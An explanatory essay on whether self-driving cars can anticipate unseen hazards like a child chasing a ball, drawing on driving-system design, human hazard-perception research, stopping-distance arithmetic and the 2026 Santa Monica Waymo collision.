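# Can self-driving cars anticipate unlikely hazards, such as a child following a ball into the road?

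## The ball, the child and how a self-driving car works

Hazard anticipation is the part of driving that consists of slowing down, or moving over, because something dangerous may be about to happen. The usual example is a ball. It rolls out from between two parked cars, and a driver who sees it brakes, because a child may come running after it. Nobody is in the road yet. Most adults make the connection at once and would struggle to explain how. Engineers who want a self-driving car to do the same have to account for each part of it, and there are five:

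1. Detect the ball, a small and fast object among the shadows and litter of an ordinary street.
2. Read it as something in play. A ball that bounces out at speed suggests that someone has just thrown or kicked it, while a flat football that has lain in the gutter all week suggests very little.
3. Infer a person who is not visible.
4. Estimate where and when that person may appear: probably from the gap that the ball came out of, and probably within a few seconds.
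5. Choose a speed from which the car could stop in time, without halting for every stray ball in the city.

The ball is in plain view when the car detects it and judges that it is in play. No camera has recorded a child, however, so the car would have to infer that one may be nearby. Most of the argument about self-driving cars has been about whether they can make that inference.

The ball is a *precursor*, a visible sign that a hazard may follow, as is an ice cream van at the kerb. The parked cars cause *occlusion*, which means that they block the view of a sensor or a driver. Two road users are in *conflict* if they will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, this happened in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a child stepped out between stopped vehicles into the path of a moving Waymo robotaxi.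 Braking once a child has come into view is a *reaction*, while braking for the ball, when a conflict is still only possible, is *anticipation*.

### How the example became an argument

The example of a child following a ball into the road was in print by 2012, in *Self-driving cars*, a white paper by the American automotive research centre CAR and the consulting firm KPMG. They had interviewed more than 25 executives, officials and other experts. *Self-driving cars* argues that a driver expects the child because people combine stored memories with what they sense, whereas artificial intelligence "cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking". The whole passage is in *Convergence in Self-Driving Vehicles*, an excerpt on the trade site Connector Supplier. Christian Schumacher, of the parts maker Continental, told the interviewers that the software would have to replace more than 16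 years of human learning.

The white paper proposed that cars broadcast their positions and intentions to one another by radio, which would reduce their need for clever software. This is an odd answer to the problem of a child chasing a ball, since the child carries no transmitter. The white paper conceded elsewhere that pedestrians would not be connected and that sensors would still have to detect them.

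In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, Adams (2015), a British geographer who writes about risk, quoted the 2012 sentence but thought that progress had already overtaken it. He called anticipating the child "the easy part of the problem", though he cited no test to show this. He was more interested in how the car would respond. If it slams on its brakes whenever a ball appears, he argued, children will make a game of throwing balls to stop it. Adults would also learn that every car must yield to them, and pedestrians and cyclists would bring city traffic to a standstill. This worry is about the car's choice of speed, so it stands whether or not he was right that anticipating the child is easy. It applies to sudden stops in particular, because a car that eases from 25 to 15 mph would entertain children much less than one that stops dead.

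Google's own account from that autumn describes a more limited ability than Adams took for granted. The company ran the self-driving project that later became Waymo, and at Halloween it asked employees' families to gather in costume around its parked cars so that the sensors and software could practise recognising children in unusual shapes. According to Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), the cars drove more cautiously when the sensors detected children nearby, because children dart about and parked cars easily hide them. Google described this as a response to children the car had already detected, and did not mention balls or any other sign of a child who had yet to appear. Korosec (2015), in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, reported that the project had 48 cars on public streets and had driven nearly 1.3 million miles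 in autonomous mode since 2009.

That August, Google had given much the same description of how its cars respond to deer, which must be visible before the cars can react. According to Waymo's *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015), the sensors detect the animal at the roadside, the software distinguishes it from an inanimate object such as a mailbox, and the car slows or stops if the deer seems to be moving into the road.

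A stopped school bus is a closer parallel to the ball, because it is a sign that a child may appear. A car that slows for one is acting before any child is in view. Fortune (2016), covering a Google patent for detecting school buses, explained that children might dash out of a bus or rush back for something they had forgotten, so the car needed to take extra care wherever children might be present. However, someone at Google had identified this hazard in advance, and the patent does not establish that the cars on the road behaved this way.

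The example returned in 2019 as part of a broader case against self-driving cars, in an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for *Aeon*, which The Next Web republished as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). A driver who sees a ball bounce past, she wrote, knows that a child or a dog may run after it, and she doubted that more training data or more explicit rules would give a car that kind of knowledge. Self-driving cars also made the opposite error, she wrote, braking for obstacles that no person would stop for, and the most common accident involving them was a human driver running into the back of one. Brendan Dixon discussed her essay within months in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…*, adding the examples of an ice cream truck and an occupied parked car whose door may open. He went further than Mitchell and denied that AI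 reasons at all. The education writer Stephen Downes disagreed in *How do you teach a car that a snowman won’t walk across the road?*, calling it a myth that drivers share a core of common knowledge and that a car needs it.

None of these writers tested a car by putting a ball in front of it. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a real incident, shown in a video that Waymo posted in June 2025, in which dogs were chasing a ball and children were chasing the dogs. According to the article, the robotaxi braked as the first dog ran out.

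### From the sensors to the brakes

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving in a self-driving car under stated conditions. For example, an ADS drives a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that developers design the system for make up its *operational design domain*. A shuttle that runs only on one campus, in daylight, at up to 15 mph has a narrow domain. A developer could avoid most stray balls by limiting its cars to motorways, but robotaxi companies have customers on residential streets, where children play.

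The older way to build an ADS is to chain separate programs together. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. The *perception* stage turns this data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and locates the car. *Prediction* uses the list to forecast where each road user may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. *Planning* then chooses a path and speed for the car, and *control* converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

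Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth (2022), in *Knowledge-based Entity Prediction for Improved Machine Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe the chain with three main modules (perception, planning and control) and identify its weak point. If perception misses something, the mistake carries through to everything downstream. The ball and the child would pass through the chain like this:

| Step | Stage | What the stage would have to produce |
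|---|---|---|
| Detect the ball | Perception | A small object with a position and a speed |
| Read it as in play | Perception | The type "ball", and a judgement that someone has just set it moving |
| Infer a person | Perception or prediction, if engineers add the function | A possible person with no sensor data behind them |
| Estimate where and when | Prediction | Likely paths out of the gap, with times and probabilities |
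| Choose a speed | Planning, which control then carries out | A speed that leaves room to stop |

Inferring from the ball that a child may follow is the difficult step. Perception lists the objects the sensors have detected, and prediction forecasts their paths. A child whom no sensor has detected is not on that list, so the system does not predict a path for the child. It could track the ball perfectly and forecast to the centimetre where it will stop, yet still give the planner a scene with no people in it.

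Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose filling the gap within perception, and they use the ball as an example. They store background facts in a knowledge graph, a database of links between things. It records that a ball is a type of toy, that children often play with toys, and that children often live in residential neighbourhoods. Software then looks for what is missing from the current scene, given what is there. One of their proposed methods comes from retailing, where analysts search receipts for goods that customers tend to buy together. In driving, it would search recorded scenes for rules such as "where A and B occur, C tends to occur too", each with a confidence figure, so a ball on a residential street might suggest that a child is nearby.

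The experiment used another method, link prediction, in which a trained model fills in the missing end of a link such as "this scene includes ...". It tested three algorithms on a knowledge graph built from PandaSet, a public collection of recorded drives. The best reached an accuracy of about 89%, and the other two reached 23% and 18%. The top score is encouraging, but the test only measures whether the software can name the types of thing that belong in a scene. To handle the ball, a car's planning software needs a prediction of which gap the child may come out of, and how soon.

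*Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (2019) describes a program that tracks a car after it disappears behind another car that is turning left. The program uses the hidden car's earlier movement to predict where and when it may reappear, and can issue a warning so that the ADS slows down. It has more information to work with than a system would have about the child, because the car was detected before it disappeared and the child has never been detected.

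A test case in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) is closer to the example of the ball and the child. A building hides the road to the left of a junction, and a car on the main road, coming from the right, rolls to a stop. From that behaviour alone, the self-driving car infers an oncoming vehicle on the left and gives way to it. The stopped car is evidence of a vehicle that no sensor has detected, just as the ball is evidence of a child. But the connection is easier to specify here, because drivers stop when another vehicle has priority, and a program can work backwards from that rule. No traffic rule links a ball to a child, so inferring the child depends on knowing what children do.

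### When one network does everything

Developers have been merging these stages. NVIDIA's *Reinventing Autonomy With Reasoning AI*, the programme for a conference event in June 2026, describes a shift from dedicated components for perception, prediction and planning to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network takes in sensor data and produces a path for the car. Engineers train the network on large amounts of recorded driving. NVIDIA sells products in this market, so its account of where the industry is heading is not neutral. *Alpamayo-R1*, one of the company's models, takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, along with text commands and the car's recent motion, according to *Training Cars to Reason*. It produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and text giving reasons for it. NVIDIA (2026) presents Alpamayo as an open family of models, simulators and driving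 data for building robotaxis.

At 25 mph a car covers about 70 metres in 6.4 seconds, so the path extends well past the moment when a child would run out. The video covers only two seconds, so a ball that crossed the road and rolled under a parked car three seconds ago no longer appears in it. Unless the system carries information over from one moment to the next, it will have no record of the ball when the child runs out.

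In a network of this kind, all five steps may happen somewhere inside, or some may not happen at all. Engineers cannot check whether the prediction module includes a possible child, because there is no such module. A network might learn from recordings of human drivers to slow down near balls without representing a child in any form. This would do no harm when a ball appears, since the car slows either way. But the car might not slow for a frisbee, a runaway scooter or anything else that suggests a child to a person but was missing from the recordings. Alpamayo-R1 also produces text, but a sentence about a child in that text is useful only if the car's path changes along with it.

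One question is whether an ADS can infer from a precursor that an unseen person may be nearby, even when no engineer listed that precursor. Another is whether it needs to. A car that already passes every row of parked cars slowly enough to stop for a child would be ready for this one, with or without the ball. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out mathematical rules for safe driving, discusses this case. No driver can see a small child behind a parked car, but a car that allowed for every possible hazard behind every obstacle would drive in an unnaturally defensive way. The paper proposes letting the car assume that other road users will not do unreasonable things.

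A ball in the road is relevant to that assumption. On an empty street, a planner can reasonably treat a child sprinting out of a particular gap as too unlikely to slow down for. Once a ball has come out of that gap, a child running out is no longer so unlikely. A car that cannot tell a street with a ball from one without must either drive slowly on both or risk not slowing down on either.

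## How human drivers anticipate hazards, and how often they fail

Psychologists have been testing drivers since the 1960s, and few of them anticipate hazards every time. Critics who doubt that a self-driving car would expect a child to follow a ball into the road tend to compare it with a human driver who always would. Researchers call the skill *hazard perception*, commonly defined as the ability to predict dangerous situations on the road. Experienced drivers usually have more of it than beginners, but the size of the gap and how often experienced drivers still fail depend heavily on how researchers measure the skill.

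### Buttons, blank screens and eye trackers

Learner drivers in the UK have had to pass a hazard perception test since November 2002. Candidates watch clips from the driver's viewpoint (computer-generated since 2015) and press a button when they spot a *developing hazard*, something that will force the driver to slow down or steer. Each hazard has a scoring window, which opens when a skilled driver could first predict what is coming and closes when the hazard is obvious. A press earns five points at the start of the window, one near the end and none outside it.

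The psychologist David Crundall, in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, quotes an example from the official guidance for the test. A press for a parked car does not score, because the car is only a potential hazard. Once its indicator starts to flash, the driver probably means to pull out, and a press does score. Candidates therefore get credit for reading signs early, but only signs that the test's designers consider strong enough.

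Crundall objects to timed tests because a slow press has several possible causes. The candidate may not have seen the hazard, may have thought it harmless, or may have waited to be sure. The UK software also does not check what the candidate was responding to. Crundall lists several studies in which timed tests failed to separate new drivers from experienced ones. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, suggest that one reason for this in developing countries may be that new drivers there meet so many hazards that they soon catch up.

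Crundall favours an alternative that removes the time pressure. The clip cuts to a black screen just before the hazard, and the participant says what the source of the hazard was, where it was and what happens next, for up to two points per answer. When researchers froze the last frame instead of cutting to black, experienced drivers did no better than inexperienced ones, probably because everybody could search the picture at leisure. The test also includes clips in which nothing happens, to discourage guessing.

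Eye tracking requires no answer from the driver. Pradhan, Fisher and colleagues put people in a driving simulator and recorded whether they looked at places a hazard might come from. This method can undercount how often drivers anticipate hazards, because a driver may watch a parked van out of the corner of an eye without looking straight at it.

### What experience adds

Crundall ran the black-screen test three times with university students. In the first experiment, 15 drivers who had passed their driving test an average of 2.1 years earlier scored 54.1% of the available points, while 15 who had passed 3.7 years earlier scored 77.8%, a very large gap for about a year and a half of extra driving. In the second, which had 42 drivers, the gap in scores was smaller (69.5% and 79.9%) even though the groups differed more in experience (1.8 and 6.4 years). The groups were small, so the size of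 the advantage is uncertain, but the more experienced drivers scored higher in all three experiments. Crundall called for other researchers to repeat them.

The first experiment also gave weaker evidence that experience makes prediction less tiring. Novices did worse on clips lasting about 44 seconds than on those lasting about 24 seconds, while experienced drivers did about equally well on both. Crundall suggests that experienced drivers may match the scene against hazards stored in long-term memory, which takes less effort than working out each one from scratch.

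Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, compared people with a much wider gap in experience. Their 105 experienced drivers had held licences for nearly 22 years on average, whereas more than half of their 73 learners had never driven on a road. Both groups watched 16 clips from the official UK test, with 18 hazards in total, and could score up to 100 points per hazard for responding early in the time window. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3. Most of the difference was in timing, since on average 86% of the experienced drivers and 84% of the learners responded within the window.

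People who have barely driven come strikingly close, perhaps because they learned much of what the test measures during their years as passengers and pedestrians. Very little of the roughly 16 years of human learning that Continental's Schumacher mentioned takes place at the wheel.

### Where the ball fits

Crundall divides hazards by their precursors. In a *behavioural prediction* hazard, the precursor is the road user who becomes the hazard, such as a pedestrian who glances over her shoulder, turns towards a crossing and steps out. In an *environmental prediction* hazard, the precursor is part of the surroundings, usually something that could hide a road user. His examples include a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked bus and a car reversing out of a driveway behind a row of parked vehicles. The child in Santa Monica, who stepped out between stopped vehicles, would belong in this group.

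His third experiment compared the two types of hazard, using ten clips of each. It tested 15 novices, who were still learning or had held a full licence for less than a year, and 15 experienced drivers, who had held one for at least three years. Overall, the experienced drivers scored 81.6% and the novices 59.6%. The experienced drivers did about equally well on both types, while the novices were only slightly behind them on the behavioural hazards but far behind on the environmental ones.

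A ball fits neither type exactly, and Crundall does not discuss one. It is not a behavioural precursor, because the ball is not itself the hazard. It also differs from an ordinary environmental precursor such as a parked van, which shows all day that somebody could be hiding there. A ball that has just bounced out is evidence that somebody is there, and the evidence is strongest for the next few seconds.

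The environmental type is still the closer match, because in both cases the driver has to see one thing and predict another. If so, new drivers should find it harder to predict a child from a ball than to predict that a child already standing at the kerb will step out. This is an inference from other hazards, though, and the ball may be an exception because so many people have heard of that example.

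### How often experienced drivers miss the sign

Eye tracking gives the least flattering results. *Age-related changes in visual exploratory behavior in a natural scene setting* summarises a 2005 study by Pradhan and colleagues, who judged from drivers' gaze whether they had recognised the risk in a scenario. About 26% of young novices had, compared with 40% of young experienced drivers and 70% of older drivers. The figures from the different methods look like this:

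| Study | What counts as success | Novices or learners | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crundall, black screen, three experiments | Share of available points | 54% to 70% | 78% to 82% |
| Helman and colleagues, UK test clips | Responding within the scoring window | 84% | 86% |
| Pradhan and colleagues, eye tracking | Gaze that shows recognition of the risk | 26% | 40% (younger), 70% (older) |

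Experienced drivers fail to anticipate hazards between about one time in seven and three times in five, depending on how this is measured. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. For example, the 14% who did not respond in time on the UK clips may include some who pressed too early, and the eye-tracking figures leave out anyone who noticed the risk without looking directly at it.

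On balance, the video tests probably overestimate how well drivers anticipate hazards, because participants know that hazards are coming and have nothing else to do. Crundall describes an experiment by McKenna and Farrand in which people took a timed test while producing random letters. The extra task slowed the experienced drivers more than the novices, and the two groups then performed about equally well. A driver holding a conversation may therefore lose much of the benefit of experience, although making up random letters is harder than most conversations.

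Most of Crundall's clips also ended at the last moment, when the evidence was strongest. In his second experiment, he ended some of them about 1.25 seconds sooner, when the precursor had only just come into view. A car at 25 mph covers about 14 metres in that time, a large part of the distance that early braking could gain. With the earlier ending, accuracy across all drivers fell from 88.1% to 56.9%. Confidence fell much less, from 4.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. The novices were as confident as the experienced drivers, although they were less accurate.

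Drivers seem to pay particularly little attention to precursors in their surroundings. In an earlier simulator study by Crundall and colleagues, every group, including the driving instructors, was slow to look at them and less likely to look at all. Crundall suggests that drivers need to look directly at a parked van only when they are close enough for somebody stepping out from behind it to matter. His later experiment gives this some support, because the experienced drivers predicted those hazards well, but it did not track their eye movements.

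### From noticing to slowing down

Drivers who press a button when they predict a hazard in a test may not slow down for one on the road. Predicting that a child will run out is useful only if the driver also slows down, and the evidence that people do this is weaker.

Many novices seem to fall behind in judging danger. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response*, many studies have found that young novices spot hazards on video about as quickly as experienced drivers do, while others have found that novices then take longer to respond. People respond sooner to hazards they rate as riskier. A driver could therefore see and recognize the ball but carry on because it does not look dangerous.

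*A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation* found that experienced riders in a motorcycle simulator slowed down more than first-time riders near places where a hazard might occur. The researchers concluded that novices have more accidents because they are less aware of the coming danger, not because they ride faster.

Results for car drivers are more mixed. *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* found that drivers usually acted in advance to prevent a collision when the hazard was in plain view, but even then they perceived hazards from pedestrians less well than hazards from cyclists or vehicles. When the hazard was hidden, as a child behind a parked car would be, drivers were less able to perceive danger from pedestrians and vehicles.

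*Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* describes a study design that would suit a test of whether drivers react to a ball before a child appears. The researchers chose simulated routes on which a precursor was visible from about 50 metres away, and they counted early braking or an early release of the accelerator as a sign of hazard perception. At 25 mph, a driver covers 50 metres in about four and a half seconds.

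Scores on video tests are somewhat related to how people drive on real roads. Hill and colleagues found that scores on their timed test predicted how often drivers braked heavily in everyday driving, according to *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception*, which used clips from the same test. Heavy braking often means the driver responded late. Older drivers in the study by Pradhan and colleagues recognised far more risks than younger ones, but older drivers as a group do not have a lower fatality rate. Pradhan and colleagues thought the extra awareness made up for declines in other abilities. Fatality rates are also only a rough guide to how people drive, because they depend partly on how well people survive crashes.

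### Training and crashes

Hazard perception improves with training. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) reviews experiments in which instructors paused films of traffic and asked drivers what might happen next. The drivers later did better on tests that used different scenes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a computer-based course of this type called Risk Awareness and Perception Training. In 2009, Pradhan and colleagues used eye tracking to show that learners carried their training over from video to real roads. Crundall points out that researchers who train people to look at the edge of a parked bus often check only whether they look there, not whether they drive more safely afterwards.

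The best UK evidence on crashes comes from a large 2008 study of new drivers by Wells and colleagues, which Helman, Grayson and Parkes summarise. It covers collisions on public roads in the first year of driving, excluding low-speed ones. Wells and colleagues estimated that introducing the hazard perception test reduced these collisions by 11.3%, and reduced those for which the driver accepted some blame by 17.4%. However, they could be 95% confident only that the true reductions were at least 0.3% and 3%, respectively.

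Drivers who score higher on the test also tend to crash less. The highest-scoring group had an estimated 9.4% fewer of these collisions than the lowest-scoring group, and 15.6% fewer of those in which the driver accepted some blame. NHTSA cites a similar finding by Horswill and colleagues that new drivers who failed a hazard perception test were more likely to crash in the following year. These comparisons cannot show that the skill itself prevents crashes, because people who take more care over a test may also drive more carefully.

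Helman and Weekley (2024), in *Driver2020*, report a randomised trial that avoids that problem. Researchers randomly chose which British learners aged 17 to 24 to offer extra hazard perception training, and those learners could accept or ignore the offer. After a year of driving, the 803 people in the training group reported 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles and the 948 in the control group reported 0.045. The difference was not statistically significant.

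This is weak evidence against the training, because only 11% of those offered it completed even one module. If the training had prevented 17% of collisions among them, collisions across the whole group would have fallen by about 2%, far too little to detect in a sample of this size. Both groups also had to pass the official test, so the trial measured the effect of extra training on people who had probably practised already. Those who took up the training needed slightly fewer attempts at the theory test (1.19 on average, compared with 1.37) and reported speeding a little less often in their first three months.

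Low take-up is consistent with the view of TRL, the British transport research laboratory that developed the UK test. TRL had argued that the best way to get learners to train voluntarily was to make a hazard perception test part of getting a licence. That reasoning still looks sound. The compulsory test probably prevents some crashes, but optional training on top of it has not been shown to add any benefit.

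### Familiar hazards and unforeseen ones

Hazard perception research gives little support to the claim that human drivers cope well with situations they have never met, mainly because it hardly tests such situations. People who argue that self-driving cars lack common sense often make this claim. Anyone who films a clip or programmes a simulator has already thought of the hazard, and most of the hazards are ordinary ones, such as a pedestrian behind a bus or a car pulling out. Good scores show that drivers are skilled with the kinds of hazard they have met before, or could easily have met.

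Some results do suggest that drivers learn something more general. Helman, Grayson and Parkes describe a study of 911 American high school students in which new drivers had 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles during their first 250 miles. This fell to about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles, too short a distance to meet every kind of hazard, so some of what they learned may have been general. But they were also learning to control a car and judge gaps in traffic, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they got better at predicting unfamiliar events. Trained drivers who do better on clips they have not seen before are also generalising, but only to new examples of familiar hazards.

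The usual explanations of drivers' expertise rely on familiarity. According to *Self-explaining roads*, drivers learn the regular patterns of the road environment, which helps them predict where hazards are likely to be. Experienced drivers adapt their scanning to the type of road, while novices tend to scan every road in the same way. This knowledge is valuable outside a school when classes end, but it should help less with an event that follows none of the usual patterns.

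Helman, Grayson and Parkes report similar findings for other skills, where training in one setting almost never carries over to another unless the two match closely. With practice, slow but flexible thinking gives way to fast responses that suit particular situations. They use this to explain why lessons with an instructor do so little to prevent crashes once people drive alone. However, learners who had practised more in busy town centres went longer before their first collision, perhaps because those lessons were more like their later driving.

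Ordinary driving also gives people little feedback about rare hazards. New drivers in the Driver2020 trial reported roughly one collision for every 25,000 miles, even though young novices in the eye-tracking study missed most of the risks. Nothing comes out from behind the van nearly always, so a driver might ignore every stray ball for decades without hitting anyone, and would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

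People may still handle strange situations well by reasoning from general knowledge, or by slowing down when a scene makes no sense. To test this, researchers would need hazards that drivers had never seen or heard of but could predict by reasoning. A ball rolling into the road would not work, because most adults already know that a child may follow it.

One clip in the 2025 study of the UK test comes slightly closer. Helman and colleagues could not describe it in detail, because it belongs to the official test, but they say it contained several unusual things. On one of its hazards, the experienced drivers averaged 31.8, their lowest score on any of the 18, while the learners averaged 44.6. A result from a single hazard is weak evidence. The researchers guessed that the learners had recognised the combination from their training materials. If so, the learners too were relying on having seen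 something like it before.

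## Braking after a child appears and slowing down before

Slowing down for a ball leaves a driver more room to stop if a child follows it. A short formula shows how much room a car needs:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Speed is in metres per second, delay in seconds and deceleration in metres per second squared. The first part, speed × delay, is the distance the car covers before its brakes take hold. For a human driver, the delay is the time needed to see the child, decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal. For an ADS, it is the time needed to process the sensor data and apply the brakes. The second part, speed² / (2 × deceleration), is the distance the car covers while braking. A car that brakes steadily takes speed / deceleration seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, and multiplying that time by that average speed gives the braking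 distance.

The distances below assume steady braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The two delays are also assumptions.

| Speed | Delay of 0.2 seconds (a quick ADS) | Delay of 1 second (a human driver) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 15 mph | 4.6 m | 9.9 m |
| 17 mph | 5.6 m | 11.7 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 20.1 m |

Slowing down early shortens both the distance a car travels before it brakes and the braking distance, while reacting faster shortens only the first. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The human driver at 10 mph can stop in about the same distance as the ADS at 17 mph, so at these speeds driving about 7 mph slower makes up for reacting 0.8 seconds later.

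Early slowing can also be gentle. A driver who slows from 25 to 15 mph at 2 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds and 20 metres, and can then stop within 10 metres instead of the 20 needed at 25 mph.

If a child appears too close for the car to stop, a related formula gives the speed at impact:

impact speed² = speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance covered while braking

As a car brakes, the square of its speed falls steadily with distance, so it loses much of its speed just before it stops. A car braking from 17 mph at 7 m/s² is still moving at about 8 mph one metre before it stops. An extra metre in which to brake can therefore let the car stop short of a child it would otherwise have hit at about 8 mph.

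### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned left into 24th Street and hit a nine-year-old girl. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March.

The robotaxi, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody in it, was heading north at 17 mph in clear weather on a dry road. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi, and moved towards its front. She then quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the large SUV ahead. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan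 called 911. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

She came from the robotaxi's left, so she had crossed almost its full width when it hit her. A slightly slower car might have missed her without having to stop.

The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. In College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a blogger who visited the school soon afterwards accused the car of speeding because he thought the 15 mph limit applied at that spot. The crash location given by the NTSB does not support that claim, but its account does not give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone, which the car had left only about two seconds before the impact.

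The first reports described the scene differently. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions vehicles stopped in the opposing lane but does not describe any of them as double-parked. In the NTSB's account, the SUV was waiting in the queue.

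The difference affects which warning signs the self-driving car had. A double-parked SUV outside a school is unusual and might put a driver on guard, while a queue at a stop sign is ordinary traffic. But children also get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time, as happened here. The self-driving car had just dropped off its own passenger in front of the same school.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the ADS detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its "peer-reviewed model", Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 14 mph it would have had more than five times as much energy as at 6 mph. If the estimate is right, quick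 braking may have spared her a much worse injury.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. A fast reaction after the child appeared would not show that the car had anticipated the danger. NHTSA also expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause.

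Neither agency had reported findings by 9 November 2026, when *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, briefly mentioned the January investigation. The article was mainly about a new NHTSA inquiry into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

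A stopped school bus is one of the clearest signs that a child may step into the road, so this record is a reason not to assume that the cars handle subtler signs well. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that school officials in Atlanta and Austin had already asked Waymo to stop offering rides at drop-off and pick-up times. Keeping the cars away at those hours would be a crude form of anticipation, but it would not depend on the software recognising anything.

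### How close the car came to stopping

Waymo's statement gives speeds but no distances, delays or braking rates, so we can only estimate how close the car came to stopping by making assumptions. If, as before, the delay was 0.2 seconds and the car braked at 7 m/s², it would have travelled 1.5 metres before braking began and another 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. The girl would therefore have appeared about 5 metres ahead, and the car would have hit her about 0.9 seconds later.

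At that rate of braking, a car doing 6 mph needs another half a metre to stop. If the robotaxi had started at about 16 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped just short of her. A driver with a one-second delay would have had to be doing about 9 mph to stop in time. At 17 mph, that driver would have travelled 7.6 metres before the brakes took hold and hit her at full speed.

The next table shows the results under different assumptions. In each row, the girl's distance ahead of the car is calculated from Waymo's two speeds, with the contact speed taken as exactly 6 mph. The last two columns give the highest speeds from which the robotaxi and a driver who reacts in one second could have stopped in that distance.

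| Assumed delay of the robotaxi | Assumed braking | Girl appears at | Robotaxi could stop from | One-second driver could stop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 5.1 m | 16 mph | 9 mph |
| 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 6.6 m | 16 mph | 10 mph |
| 0.2 s | 9 m/s² | 4.3 m | 16 mph | 8 mph |
| 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 7.4 m | 16 mph | 12 mph |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 8.9 m | 16 mph | 13 mph |

The robotaxi's figure hardly changes under any of these assumptions, because a car that has already slowed to 6 mph is very close to stopping. The human driver's figure is much less certain. Both figures are slightly too strict, because a car that had slowed down earlier would have been further away when the girl appeared.

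On the first row's assumptions, a robotaxi travelling at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet before the crash site, would have stopped with about half a metre to spare. At 25 mph, the limit where the crash happened, it would have hit her at more than 20 mph.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

The 14 mph figure is for a hypothetical driver, and it depends heavily on how fast that driver reacts. On the same assumptions, a driver who hit the girl at 14 mph would have reacted after about half a second, 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi. A driver who reacted after 0.4 seconds would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who reacted after 0.7 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Waymo published its figure without a margin of error.

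Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but the description fits NIEON, its standard reference driver model. A reference driver model describes mathematically how a specified human driver would respond, so that an ADS can be compared with that driver. NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, this driver is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and looks through the windscreen at the road ahead throughout the conflict.

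To give such a driver a response time, engineers first have to decide when to start timing. This is easy in a laboratory, where a researcher can switch on a light and time how long a volunteer takes to brake. In traffic, there is often no clear moment to "start the clock", as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. Its solution, from earlier work by the Waymo researcher Johan Engström and colleagues, is to start timing at surprise, when the first evidence appears that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver responds once enough of that evidence has built up.

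Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, use a simple version of this idea, which Waymo fitted to recordings of people driving in ordinary traffic:

response time = a fixed amount + a multiple of the ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising evidence takes to build. People respond quickly when the car in front brakes abruptly, because the evidence builds at once, and more slowly when another car drifts gradually out of its lane. Waymo argues that the usual fixed response times underestimate how quickly people respond to sudden events and overestimate how quickly they respond to gradual ones.

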